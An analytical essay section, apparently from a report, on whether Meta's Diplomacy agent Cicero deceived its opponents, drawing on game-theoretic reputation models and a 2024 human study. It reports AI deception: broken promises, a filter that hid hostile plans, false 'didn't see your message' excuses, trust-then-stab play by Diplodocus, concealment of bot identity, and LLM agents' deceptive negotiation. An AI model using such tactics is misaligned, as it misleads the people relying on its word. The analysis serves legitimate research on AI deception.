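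When a person promises support, the listener normally understands that the matter is settled and that the speaker will reconsider only for a good reason. Cicero, however, could drop an agreement after the next message for a small gain. England could therefore be misled about how firmly Cicero was committed, even when it was right about what Cicero planned at that moment. The rule prevented some contradictions between Cicero's messages and its plans, but it did not require Cicero to keep to a plan or to warn anyone when the plan changed.

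Park and colleagues' standard, by contrast, is too strict if taken literally. It requires an agent to uphold its commitments, so it treats every broken promise as dishonest. Suppose France promises to support an English attack, but Germany then threatens Paris. If France tells England before the deadline that it needs its army at home, England can change its orders. Few people would call this deceptive, even though France broke its promise.

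A more reasonable rule would require an agent either to keep a promise or to give notice in time for the other player to respond. Cicero could easily have followed this rule when it needed to defend itself, but giving notice before an attack would have made the attack less effective, because the victim could have prepared. The value filter was meant to block messages that gave away this kind of information. To follow the rule, Cicero would have had to give up some advantageous attacks, not just send more messages.

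### Classifying Cicero by what it did

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) classifies Cicero as deceptive by function, regardless of what its developers wanted. It uses a definition by Ward and colleagues, under which an agent deceives a target about a proposition if it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target accepts the proposition although it is false, and the agent does not itself act as though it were true. The definition bases belief on behavior, so an agent believes something if it would act differently were it false. An agent can deceive under this definition without making a false statement.

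Suppose England accepts the proposition "France will not attack England this turn" and leaves its coast open, but Cicero, playing France, has ordered an attack. Cicero is not acting as though the proposition were true. It is harder to establish whether Cicero *intentionally* caused England's decision. Starace and colleagues point to Cicero's value filter, which they say rejects messages that would disclose hostile intent and leaves the friendly ones.

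The filter is the right part of the system to examine because it compared messages by their expected effect on the recipient's moves. But it was less thorough than the description suggests. It applied only in a minority of situations and removed only the lowest-scoring candidate messages, so a revealing message could get through.

Starace and colleagues also say that Cicero deceived its opponents about its identity, since they took it for a person. Their definition fits this case less well, because Cicero's orders did not depend on whether it was a human or a program, so its behavior gives little evidence that it took either to be true. Meta's researchers, however, knew that it was a program and chose not to tell the players. Starace and colleagues hold developers responsible when they design a system to promote a claim that the system does not represent as true.

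They accept that Meta built Cicero to be honest, and describe its deception as an unanticipated result of pursuing goals in a game where revealing hostile plans puts a player at a disadvantage. That may be true of the broken promises, but it is hard to say of the withheld plans, because the team foresaw that Cicero might reveal too much and built a filter to prevent it.

The paper ranks research on deceptive AI by how much harm its methods could do, on a scale modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. Cicero falls in the second of four levels. The harm to its 82 opponents was limited to lost games and misplaced trust, but the same method of writing messages from a hidden plan could be adapted for fraud. The classification does not imply that Cicero was malicious or deceived people often.

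### How much the selected transcripts prove

Park and colleagues discuss only four cases. Two come from a single game, and the other two come from earlier accounts. They say they found numerous examples but do not report how many promises Cicero made or what share it broke. Four striking examples over 40 games could come from an agent that kept nearly all its promises or from one that broke half of them.

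This matters because Park and colleagues claim that Cicero deceived regularly. They write that it "systematically betrayed its allies", and their definition of deception requires a regular pattern. Cicero's design gives some reason to expect one, since the planner would break a promise whenever the gain was large enough, but the design doesn't show how often that happened. The examples also don't show that Cicero won Game 438141 because of deception. It finished that game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up, and it might have won with honest messages too.

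To measure how often Cicero broke its word, researchers have to match promises with orders across many games. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) describes how Wongkamjan and colleagues did this. If Germany promised to support an English invasion of Sweden, they checked whether Germany gave that order. This method catches broken promises that nobody complained about, but it doesn't show whether Germany was lying from the start or changed its mind later.

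Popular Science reported that Meta was releasing Cicero's code and model, which would allow a more direct investigation. A researcher could try to recreate the position just before the North Sea promise, run the planner many times and count how often it chose to attack England. Because parts of the system choose at random, this would show what Cicero was likely to have been planning, not necessarily what it planned in that game. If it nearly always chose to attack, Meta's explanation would be much harder to believe.

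Another defense of Cicero is that it could not intend betrayal in the way a person can. A human player may spend several turns building trust in order to exploit it later. Cicero could benefit from an ally's trust, but it could not plan to build that trust for a later betrayal because it did not model the long-term effects of its messages.

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, a paper on deception and reasoning about other minds, similarly contrasts Cicero, which it describes as having come to hide information without an explicit model of its opponent, with agents whose deception targets how others draw conclusions. This slightly overstates the contrast, because Cicero did predict how a message would change the recipient's orders, and its value filter used that prediction. Cicero had a model of what its opponents would do, but no detailed model of what they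 believed or why.

The defense is therefore most convincing against the charge that Cicero cultivated allies over many turns to betray them. It is weaker when the promise and the attack come in the same turn, because Cicero could then predict that a reassuring message would make its attack more profitable. Even so, the planner did not decide which lies to tell. According to Brown and colleagues, it produced a single intended set of orders for Cicero to avoid inconsistency between what Cicero said and what it did. Cicero could choose a message because the message concealed an attack, but it had no separate false plan to present to the victim.

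## Arguments for and against honesty as a way to win

Cicero could not invent a false plan, and whether this hurt its play depends on how useful lying is in Diplomacy. Several members of Meta's team thought honesty was an advantage because liars lose their allies. The opposing view is that a player who never lies gives up some of the moves that decide games.

### Why honesty might win

Diplomacy players need each other's help almost every turn. An ally who catches a player lying has little reason to support that player's moves again, and may join an opponent. Alexander Miller of the Cicero team, posting as MetaAI_Official, wrote that the best players lie "very infrequently because it destroys the trust they've built".

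*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' stories about surprising AI behavior, includes an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero. He says there was "a good strategic reason" for making Cicero's messages match its plans. Lying "has to be done sparingly to be effective", because each lie makes the other player less likely to believe the next message. On this view, a player who lies about something minor uses up trust that would have been more useful later.

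Zijlstra's reasoning supports lying rarely, but a player can accept it and still plan to lie once, when it matters most. Munro holds roughly that position. Goff makes a much stronger claim, that Cicero played better when it did not lie at all, and even when it announced its attacks. Zijlstra's reasoning does not support that claim.

The rarity of lies among the best players doesn't show that honesty made them the best. Strong tacticians may need to lie less. They may also be better at misleading people through silence and true statements, which don't count as lies. And a habit that suits people may not suit a program. Dharna and colleagues suggest that human experts keep a safety margin to get consistent results, while agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for a reward) accept more risk for a higher average.

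### Why deception might win

Since only one player can win outright, anyone trying to do so will probably have to attack an ally at some point. Announcing the attack would lose most of its benefit, so an honest player has to either say nothing or lie.

According to Zijlstra, Cicero usually stopped writing to a player once it had decided to attack them or do something else they would dislike. Its candidate messages were honest about the plan, and the value filter rejected all of them. Cicero also sometimes failed to reply when an ally turned down its proposal and suggested one that was worse for Cicero.

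An agent can avoid lying by going quiet before it attacks, but the silence can give its plan away. If it writes to its friends at other times, an opponent who has noticed the pattern will treat silence as a warning and defend. A liar does not have this problem, because its reassuring messages look the same whether or not an attack is coming. Cicero's opponents had little chance to learn the pattern, since most of them met it in only a few games and did not know it was a program.

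Cicero also often apologized after making a move that annoyed an ally it still planned to work with. It would open the next turn by saying that it had not seen the ally's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumes that it learned this from human players, who often make such excuses after a silence. The excuse was almost certainly false, since Cicero recomputed its plan whenever a message arrived. The filter for contradictions checked messages only against the coming orders, so it would not have caught a false statement about the previous turn.

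Zijlstra says the excuse worked "surprisingly well" as long as Cicero did not use it repeatedly on the same player. Allies often forgave the move as an understandable mistake, and Cicero kept both the better position and the ally. This supports the case for deception, because a false statement helped Cicero avoid the usual consequences of letting an ally down. It also supports Zijlstra's point about restraint, because the excuse stopped working when repeated. His account is a recollection, however, and he gives no figures for how often the excuse worked or failed.

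An agent can exploit trust without using words. Zijlstra also played against Diplodocus, an agent that Meta built for no-press Diplomacy. In one game, Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centers early, which players usually take as an act of war. It then built fleets and repeatedly gave his units support they did not need, which he read as an offer to cooperate. When he began working with it and left himself slightly open, it "immediately launched a crippling attack". One game cannot show whether Diplodocus planned the attack while offering support, but the friendly signals made the attack more effective.

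Finally, a betrayal hurts the betrayer less if nobody remembers it. Cicero's league was anonymous, so players it betrayed in one game could not hold that against it in the next. In a club where the same people meet every month, players can distrust someone for years after a betrayal.

### When keeping a promise pays

Game theorists compare what a player gains at once by breaking a promise with what the other player's trust would have been worth over the rest of the game. Let *G* be the one-time gain from a stab, over and above what loyal play would bring that turn. Let *V* be the value of the ally's help each turn, and let *d* be the probability that the game continues for another turn. If the ally never cooperates again after a stab, keeping the promise pays when

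*G* < *V* × (*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …) = *V* × *d*/(1 − *d*)

The terms in the brackets shrink because help two turns from now is worth something only if the game lasts that long. A player who values later gains less than immediate ones can also use a lower *d* to reflect that.

Suppose England would gain three supply centers by stabbing Germany, while their alliance is worth one center a turn. If *d* is the chance of another turn after each one, England can expect *d*/(1 − *d*) more turns on average. When *d* is 0.75, that is three turns, so the alliance would bring in three centers, the same as the stab. England should keep its word if *d* is higher and attack if it is lower. For example, it can expect nine more turns if *d* is 0.9, but only one if *d* is 0.5.

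The result depends mostly on whether Germany notices the betrayal and remembers it. Germany will easily notice if England takes a German center, because everyone sees the orders, but a betrayal is harder to recognize when England fails to send promised support and says it mistyped the order or missed a message. If Germany blames England only half the time, the expected loss of trust halves and the threshold rises.

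| Situation | Honesty pays if *d* is above |
|---|---|
| The stab gains three centers and ends an alliance worth one center a turn | 0.75 |
| Germany blames England for the betrayal only half the time | 0.86 |
| England finds a new ally worth half a center a turn | 0.86 |
| Germany also retaliates, costing England half a center a turn | 0.67 |

A player who betrays an ally may still find a new one because Diplomacy players negotiate in private. France can see that England attacked Germany, but not what England had promised. Germany can tell France about the promise, but it would have a reason to claim this even if England had promised nothing. England may therefore lose only Germany's trust. Retaliation makes betrayal less attractive, and researchers at DeepMind have used simulated players to test whether punishing broken agreements is enough to make honesty advantageous.

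England must also consider whether Germany will stay loyal. Suppose the game has a 90 percent chance of continuing each turn, but Germany has only an 80 percent chance of staying loyal each turn. The alliance then has a 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 chance of surviving each turn, which is below 0.75, so England should attack even though the game will probably last a long time. Germany can reason the same way about England. Two players who would both prefer a lasting alliance may betray each other because each expects the other to do so.

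The argument for honesty also weakens near the end of the game. In the last three of the 16 negotiating turns in Cicero's longest league games, an alliance worth one center a turn could no longer gain as much as a three-center stab. If both players know this, each has a reason to attack just before the other does, and the alliance may break down earlier and earlier. The choice is even simpler for a player with 15 centers, because three more would win the game and a ruined reputation would no longer matter.

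An agent also has to consider these future losses when it chooses its moves. Dharna and colleagues describe experiments with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which each side does better in any single round by cheating. Agents that learned independently cheated continuously, while agents that allowed for how their own actions would change what the other agent learned arrived at tit for tat, cooperating first and retaliating only if the other cheated. Cicero's planner could not work out how much trust a lie would lose, but Meta's team gave it some protection against that loss by tying its messages to its plans.

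### Building trust in order to exploit it

In the simple calculation, England and Germany know what each other wants. Real players are unsure whether an ally is loyal or waiting for a chance to attack. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an agent who must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. This gives agents a reason to build a reputation by providing accurate information or useful help, which can sustain a long partnership without a binding contract. But the theory also covers situations in which an agent benefits from exploiting that reputation.

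This gives an enemy a reason to behave like a friend for a time. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives an example in which a committee fills a post in each of five periods. It can appoint a safe candidate, worth 0.5 to it, or a more talented one, worth 1 if he behaves well and 0 if he behaves badly. The committee thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the talented candidate prefers to behave well. If it chose only once, it would appoint the safe candidate, because the talented one's expected value is only one-third.

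With five periods, an untrustworthy candidate has a reason to behave well at first. In each period he holds the post, he gets 3 from behaving badly and 2 from behaving well. Once the committee finds him out, it stops appointing him, and he gets only 1 per period. In Salonen and Wiberg's solution, the committee appoints the talented candidate, who behaves well for the first three periods whether or not he is trustworthy. An untrustworthy candidate behaves badly with probability one half in the fourth period and always does in the fifth.

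The untrustworthy candidate does better by waiting to behave badly. He collects 2 in each of the first three periods and can expect 4 in total from the last two, for a total of 10. If he had behaved badly at the start, he would have received 3 and then 1 in each of the remaining four periods, for a total of 7. The committee also gains from his pretense, since it gets good work for three periods. Uncertainty about his motives thus sustains cooperation that would otherwise have unraveled.

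In this example, both types of candidate have the same record for three periods, which makes an agent's honesty hard to judge. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe a general pattern in which early trust-building typically comes before exploitation, after which the trust is gone. If Diplomacy players follow this pattern, they will break most of their promises late in the game or when a stab gains a lot. A low overall rate of broken promises would then be weak evidence about whether deception helped them win.

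A player who mixes truth with lies may do better than one who always tells the truth. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) studies a sender who always wants the listener to act, while the listener wants to act only when conditions are right. Suppose England always wants Germany to march east, but marching is good for Germany only when Russia is weak, and Russia is weak in 30 percent of turns. If England always reports the truth, Germany marches in 30 percent of turns. If England also falsely reports that Russia is weak in 40 percent of the other turns, Germany hears that report in 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 58 percent of turns, and the report is true about 52 percent of the time. Germany should still act on it if a wrong move hurts Germany as much as a right one helps, so England gets its way almost twice as often.

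In Mathevet and colleagues' model, a sender with a very high reputation lies whenever it suits him, and the listener still believes him. When his reputation is lower, he mixes truth and lies. But the listeners in the model are anonymous and care only about the decision in front of them. A Diplomacy player who discovers that an ally has been lying may refuse to act on a report that is probably true, or attack the ally to punish the lie. The model is therefore a better guide to one-off encounters than to alliances.

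Concern for reputation can also make a well-meaning player less truthful. Morris (1997) gives the example of a social scientist advising a policymaker. She is not racist, but her honest advice on one issue matches what many racists recommend. If she gives it, the policymaker will be less likely to trust her later, so she may lie now to keep her influence. In Diplomacy, England might sincerely want to warn Germany about a French attack, but a player trying to start a war between Germany and France would send the same warning, so England may keep quiet.

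### Honesty and resolve

Governments face a similar problem when they make threats. A state that would fight over a disputed territory wants its opponent to know that, but a state that would not fight has a reason to make the same threat. Sartori (2002), in *The Might of the Pen*, treats diplomacy as cheap talk in an indefinitely repeated game, where similar states face different situations over time. Honest diplomacy is possible because a state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate for a while and is less likely to get what it wants in the near future.

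A state can therefore gain by giving way on issues it doesn't care much about. In the book *Deterrence by Diplomacy*, Sartori argues that states sometimes concede when a bluff might have worked, because this keeps their threats believable when an issue is worth a fight. In the earlier calculation, the one-time gain is what the state could win by bluffing over a minor issue, and the value of continued trust comes from settling later, more important disputes without a war.

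Such a state relies on a reputation for honesty. Many other accounts of threats emphasize a reputation for resolve, meaning a willingness to risk war for what one wants. A state can have one reputation without the other. Suppose Austria holds Greece, Turkey wants it, and Austria tells Turkey in advance what it will do if Turkey attacks.

| What Austria tells Turkey | What Austria does | Reputation for honesty | Reputation for resolve |
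|---|---|---|---|
| It will fight for Greece | Fights | Rises | Rises |
| It will fight for Greece | Gives way | Falls | Falls |
| Turkey can have Greece | Gives way | Rises | Falls |
| Turkey can have Greece | Fights | Falls | Rises |

A stab has much the same effect as the bottom row. The other players may learn that Austria is dangerous, which has some value, but they also learn that its promises of peace are worthless. A stab is a good choice if Austria needs to frighten the other players more than it needs their help. A player with four centers needs a great deal of help, but may need little once it is close to 18.

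A reputation for honesty is also more flexible than a reputation for always doing the same thing. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) compares the two for a firm that sells to a series of customers. If a customer trusts the firm, it earns 1 from high quality in periods when high quality is cheap to produce and loses 1 when it is expensive. If high quality is cheap 75 percent of the time, a firm that has to produce it every time to keep its reputation earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average. A firm with a reputation for honesty can announce low quality in the expensive periods and make no sale, so it earns 0.75 on average. Similarly, an honest Diplomacy player can decline to help an ally this turn without losing the ally's trust.

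But honesty is not always rewarded. Fudenberg and colleagues show that customers may come to believe that only a dishonest firm would advertise high quality. An honest firm then has a reason to announce low quality, so nobody buys and it never gets to prove them wrong. This problem disappears if, in each period, there is a small chance that the firm can produce only high quality and a small chance that it can produce only low quality. Some promises of high quality must then come from honest firms, so customers can't dismiss them all, and a patient firm that keeps its word can eventually win their trust. The argument holds only if later customers can see whether the firm kept its earlier promises, which Cicero's opponents could do only within a single game.

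A reputation for resolve may also carry over poorly when circumstances change. *International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (Sartori, 2016) finds that when a state's willingness to fight is very likely to change between disputes, its past behavior gives it no reputation for resolve that affects later challengers. Positions in Diplomacy change every turn, so how hard Austria fought for Greece in 1903 may be a poor guide to how hard it will fight for Serbia in 1905. A record of keeping promises should be more useful, since it doesn't depend on Austria wanting the same thing each time.

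Being believed does not guarantee success. Cebul and co-authors point out that most scholars trace successful coercion to credible threats, yet an earlier review of 15 prominent American attempts found that none succeeded completely. A critic writing in War on the Rocks argues that Saddam Hussein believed the United States would act against him and resisted anyway. Honesty probably helps a Diplomacy player more with promises than with threats, because an ally who believes a promise of support usually gains by cooperating, while a victim who believes a threat may have no better option than to fight.

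### The facts in dispute

Both sides can accept the calculation but disagree about the numbers in it. The case for honesty depends on players noticing most broken promises and recognizing them as betrayals. If players often attribute broken promises to mistakes or a change of mind, as some of Cicero's allies did, lying harms the liar much less than Miller and Zijlstra suggest.

The risk of lying also depends on how victims respond. Some may retaliate even when doing so hurts their own position. Others may forgive a useful ally because they need help against someone else, and a liar risks little if other players will still work with it.

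The most direct test of whether honesty helps an agent win would compare agents that are equally good at tactics but differ in whether they may lie. Cicero's league games did not make this comparison. A fair comparison would also need to account for when each agent broke its promises, since one betrayal near the end of a game can matter more than a dozen agreements kept earlier.

Both arguments depend on talk having a large effect on who wins. If Cicero won mainly by choosing better moves, neither its honesty nor its deception can have made much difference to its score.

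## How human players judged Cicero's honesty

The argument that honesty wins depends on players being able to tell who keeps their word. There is no record from the 2022 league of which of Cicero's messages its opponents believed. In a 2024 study, Wongkamjan and colleagues had people play against Cicero and judge the honesty of every message they received. People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, even though Cicero seems to have broken its word less.

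### Twenty-four games against a known bot

The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums on Discord and Reddit and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero took the remaining seats. Over 24 games, people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99, with some people playing more than once. A game typically ended after 14 movement turns of up to ten minutes each.

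Unlike Meta, Wongkamjan and colleagues told players in advance that a computer would be playing, and asked them to guess whether each opponent was a person or a program. Players also marked each message they sent as truth, lie or neutral, and each message they received as truth or lie. "Lie" covered promises the sender later broke, false claims about other players, hedging about the state of an alliance, and anything else a player felt was deceptive.

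People wrote 7,395 of the 27,665 messages in the games, about 107 per seat. Cicero wrote the other 20,270, about 205 per seat, and sent roughly two-thirds of these to other copies of itself.

### How the researchers turned messages into promised moves

Players' marks show what they thought, but not whether anyone kept a promise. To measure that, the team compared messages with orders. Suppose player *i* tells player *j* that it will make a move *a*, and Aᵢ is the set of orders that *i* finally submits. Then

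BC(*a*, Aᵢ) = 1 if *a* ∉ Aᵢ, and 0 otherwise

A value of 1 means a broken commitment. Agreeing to a move that someone else proposed counts as a commitment. If Germany agrees to send its fleet from the Skagerrak to Sweden, the value is 0 when Germany orders that move and 1 when the fleet goes anywhere else.

Working out what a message promises is the hard part. In one example, England tells Germany that it can take St. Petersburg from Russia next turn if Germany is in Sweden, and adds, "I will support you there." A program has to identify which English unit would give the support, which German unit would receive it and where that German unit would move. The message leaves most of this out because both players can see the map.

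The team used Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation that represents a sentence as a diagram of who does what to whom. Annotators first translated 8,878 messages from earlier games between people into AMR. About half (4,412) contained no move, and only 598 gave all the details. Most of the others left out details such as a unit's type, location or nationality.

The researchers then trained a language model to produce these diagrams. They scored its diagrams from 0 to 100 on how closely they matched the annotators'. The model scored 22.8 before it was given any Diplomacy examples, and the final version scored 66.6. Some of the improvement came from giving the model each message's sender and recipient, and from replacing pronouns and abbreviations with the full names of countries and provinces.

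The final model still misread some messages. In one exchange, Italy agreed to a retreat from Serbia to Budapest if an attack dislodged the unit in Serbia. The model read this as a promise to move *to* Serbia, and the detector recorded a broken commitment when Italy did not move there.

### What players suspected and what they admitted

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Recipient suspected a lie | Sender admitted a lie | Detected broken commitments |
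|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 1,005 (14.4%) | No data | 53 (0.76%) |
| Person to another person | 2,276 | 162 (7.1%) | 45 (2.0%) | 35 (1.5%) |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | No data | 273 (5.3%) | 63 (1.2%) |
| Cicero to another Cicero | 13,319 | No data | No data | 77 (0.58%) |

The table's percentages for admitted lies differ from the published ones because they use different denominators. The table divides the number of lies told to each kind of recipient by the number of messages that kind of recipient received. On that basis, people lied to Cicero about 2.7 times as often as to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues instead divide by all 7,395 human messages, and report that 3.7 percent were lies to Cicero and 0.6 percent were lies to other people. The gap between those figures is larger, about sixfold, because people sent Cicero more than twice as many messages as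 they sent each other.

Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied more to Cicero because they believed it would not hold a grudge. If so, they were reasoning as players do in a repeated game, where a lie carries little risk when the victim won't punish it. People may also have been unusually honest with each other, perhaps because someone who knows that a game includes a strong bot may see another human as a natural ally. The rate of lying in Peskov and colleagues' human-only games was 5 percent, about the same as people's rate of lying to Cicero, although the bonus for successful lies may have raised the human-only rate.

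Human players did hardly better than chance at spotting each other's lies. They suspected 162 of the 2,276 messages from other humans, and the senders had marked only five of these as lies. Picking 162 messages at random would have caught about three of the 45 that senders had marked as lies.

The results were similar when an expert labeled messages from four of the games. Players had suspected 289 of the 1,868 messages they received in this sample. The expert identified 12 lies, of which players had suspected five. Suspecting the same number of messages at random would have caught about two, so players did somewhat better than chance, but the number of lies is very small.

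The 14.4 percent figure therefore measures how Cicero came across to players and is weak evidence of how often it lied. It also weakens one part of the case for honesty, since an honest agent gains little trust if people can't tell its messages from a liar's. The argument from reputation can still work, because it depends mainly on what players notice once the orders are public.

### How often Cicero broke its word

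By the study's measure, Cicero broke commitments to people in 0.76 percent of its messages, half the rate at which people broke commitments to each other. This partly supports Meta's claim, but Wongkamjan and colleagues calculated the rate per message, and Cicero sent more messages than people did. Each copy of Cicero sent each human opponent roughly 25 messages per game, while people sent each other roughly 16. The difference is therefore smaller per opponent. Cicero broke a commitment to a given person about once in five games, and a human player did so about once in four.

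Most messages don't contain a promise, so a player could break a large share of its promises and still have a broken-commitment rate of about 1 percent per message. The most useful denominator would be the number of promises. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used this measure in a conquest game similar to *Risk*, where players also make non-binding deals in private. People playing against language-model agents kept 65.4 percent of their agreements. A mix of six models playing from the same starting positions kept 70.2 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7 percent.

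The detector was also wrong about half the time when it reported a broken commitment. In a check of 4,792 messages, experts identified 28 lies. The detector flagged 39 messages, including 20 of those 28, for a precision of 0.51 (20/39) and a recall of 0.71 (20/28).

These errors may understate the gap between Cicero's honesty and people's. The detector wrongly flagged 19 of the 4,764 messages that experts considered honest, or 0.4 percent. If it made mistakes at the same rates for everyone, the corrected share of dishonest messages would be about 0.5 percent for Cicero's messages to people and 1.6 percent for people's messages to each other.

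But the errors may well have differed between people and Cicero. The language model sometimes invented a move when a player answered just "Sure" or "Yes, I agree", which would inflate the rate for whoever wrote such replies more often. The detector also looked back only one message, so it missed promises that players worked out over a longer discussion. In one game, Germany and France agreed over many messages to keep units out of their border provinces, including the Ruhr. Germany then moved into the Ruhr, and the detector did not catch it.

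A larger limitation is that the measure covers only promises about particular moves. When a human Italy falsely told Cicero, playing Turkey, that it was open to an alliance, the message could not be checked against any order. Such lies are common. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted the 842 lies in Peskov's games and found that only 286, about a third, concerned moves. The others included feigned loyalty, false excuses and withheld information.

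Lies and broken commitments overlapped very little. In the four games that the expert labeled, players had marked 75 of their own messages as lies. The expert identified only three of these, along with 13 lies that the senders had not marked. Some of the 13 may have been sincere promises that the sender later dropped. For example, Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear, and France agreed, marked its reply as true and then moved to Burgundy. Meta's explanation that Cicero sometimes changed its mind would apply to many human players too.

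People admitted to 318 lies, but the study has no equivalent count for Cicero because nobody could ask it to mark its own. The missing count matters because an agent can keep its agreements and still deceive. O'Neill and colleagues used their agents' written reasoning to identify deceptive messages, which appeared in 20 percent of the mixed group's negotiations and 31 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Cicero did not write out its reasoning, but Wongkamjan and colleagues logged its planned moves. Checking its messages against those plans would test Meta's own standard of honesty more directly than checking them against the final orders.

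### Recognizing the bot

The team scored players' guesses about who was a bot with the F-score, which combines precision and recall:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose four of a player's six opponents are Cicero. The player marks three opponents as bots and is right about two of them. Precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4, and the F-score is 0.57. A perfect set of guesses would score 1.

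The average was 0.58 at the end of the first movement turn and rose to 0.81 by the end of the game. People playing with Cicero for the first time reached 0.77, and those who had played with it before did better. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can identify Cicero reliably, though not perfectly, and that it cannot pass as human once people know such agents may be playing.

The scores overstate how well players could recognize Cicero, because most of the opponents were bots. If Cicero is the positive class, a player who marked all six opponents in the example as bots would have a precision of 4/6 and a recall of 1, for an F-score of 0.8. Scores may have risen during the game because players learned to recognize Cicero, or because they became more willing to call everyone a bot. Returning players may have done better partly because they knew how many bots to expect. Of 42 survey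 responses, only 29 percent were from players who agreed that they could identify all the AIs.

Even so, this is very different from the 2022 league, where players voiced almost no suspicion of Cicero. The warning is an obvious reason for the change, but these games also had three to five copies of Cicero instead of one, so players could compare several opponents with the same style. They also had twice as long per turn. Bakhtin and colleagues suspected that league players missed Cicero's mistakes partly because of time pressure and partly because people make similar mistakes. League players may also have had suspicions they didn't mention in their messages.

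USC Viterbi reports that people lied more to Cicero "once they recognized it as an AI". The published lying rates don't quite establish this, because they are grouped by who the recipient was, not by who the sender thought it was. Comparing how often the same player lied to an opponent before and after identifying it as Cicero would provide better evidence.

### Why players trusted Cicero less

People may distrust a player simply because they think it is a machine. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tested the effect of the label alone by identifying each opponent on screen as human or AI, although every player was a person. The 2,234 participants played in groups of three and divided 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could make a deal without the third.

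In groups with both labels, players labeled as AI earned about 18 percent less. When players labeled human faced one partner labeled human and one labeled AI, they offered the "human" 3.3 points on average in their opening proposals and the "AI" 2.4. The earnings gap did not clearly change over the ten rounds, even though the partners stayed the same, so seeing how the supposed AI behaved did not remove it.

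However, a low offer does not necessarily mean that a player suspects lying, and other experiments have found that people do not always cooperate less with machines. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) found that, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with an AI than with another person when players could talk in every round. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, participants knew whether their partner was a human or a machine and exchanged messages with them before choosing whether to cooperate. They cooperated as much with agents designed to act fairly as with other people, but less with selfish agents and with agents that always cooperated.

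If Cicero's behavior matters that much, players probably suspected it partly because of what it wrote. Jonathan May, a co-author of the 2024 study, told USC Viterbi that Cicero's messages over a game were "garbage" and did not reflect what it was doing. This is hard to reconcile with its low rate of broken commitments, unless most of the incoherent messages promised no particular move. Such messages would still give players a reason to doubt Cicero if they misdescribed the board or contradicted earlier messages.

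Some of this confusion may have been recorded as suspicion, because players could label their own messages neutral but had to mark the messages they received as either truth or lie. A player who found a message from Cicero nonsensical had no better option than to mark it as a lie. The survey responses suggest that players generally lacked confidence in what Cicero wrote. Forty-five percent agreed that human players communicated transparently, and 17 percent said the same of the AI players. About half disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, compared with 31 percent for human players.

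Mislabeling players in Diplomacy would help separate these explanations. If people doubted a human's messages as much as Cicero's when they believed Cicero had written them, the label would be mostly responsible. If they still doubted Cicero's messages more than a human's when they believed a person had written them, the messages themselves would be the cause.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, and players may have been quicker to suspect an opponent who was taking their supply centers. Some of their suspicions may also have been justified by behavior that the detector could not detect. The silences and excuses that Zijlstra described to Dharna and colleagues do not break a promise about a move, but a player who had heard the same excuse before would have had good reason to mark it as a lie.

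## Whether Cicero's talk won its games

People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, yet it won 20 of the 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran. Those wins are evidence about the value of honesty only if Cicero's messages helped produce them. Wongkamjan and colleagues think Cicero won because of its moves, but their evidence is consistent with its messages having contributed more than they acknowledge.

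### Results by country

Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. They filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every player had been equally good. Assuming people won the other four games, a copy of Cicero won about 20 percent of the time and a person about 6 percent. Cicero also finished with more supply centers on average than people did, whichever country it played.

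| Country | People's average centers | Cicero's average centers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute these gaps to strategy. People nearly matched Cicero as Italy, which has to coordinate fleets with armies, and fell far behind as Austria, which has little coastline and needs less of that coordination. But diplomacy could also explain the figures. Austria lies between Italy, Germany, Russia and Turkey, and survives largely by getting some of them to attack somebody else. An average of one center means most people who played Austria were nearly or completely wiped out, which could result from bad moves or bad negotiation. The samples are also small. People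 played France 14 times but England only five.

### Games between copies of Cicero

To isolate the effect of talk, the researchers ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero played all seven countries. In each game, three copies chosen at random could send messages and the other four played in silence. In 60 games, the three wrote ordinary English. In another 60, their messages conveyed only the content about moves, expressed in AMR. In the last 60, the three sent random messages from old games, matched to the year and to the countries of the sender and recipient. These messages read like Diplomacy talk but usually had no connection with the position on the board.

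The researchers used a regression to estimate how a copy's country and its type of message affected its final number of supply centers. Playing France instead of Russia, the median country, added 2.8 centers (95 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 3.6). Messages containing only move content, the best type, added 0.2 centers compared with random messages (−0.5 to 0.9). Full English messages did no better, and neither type differed significantly from random messages.

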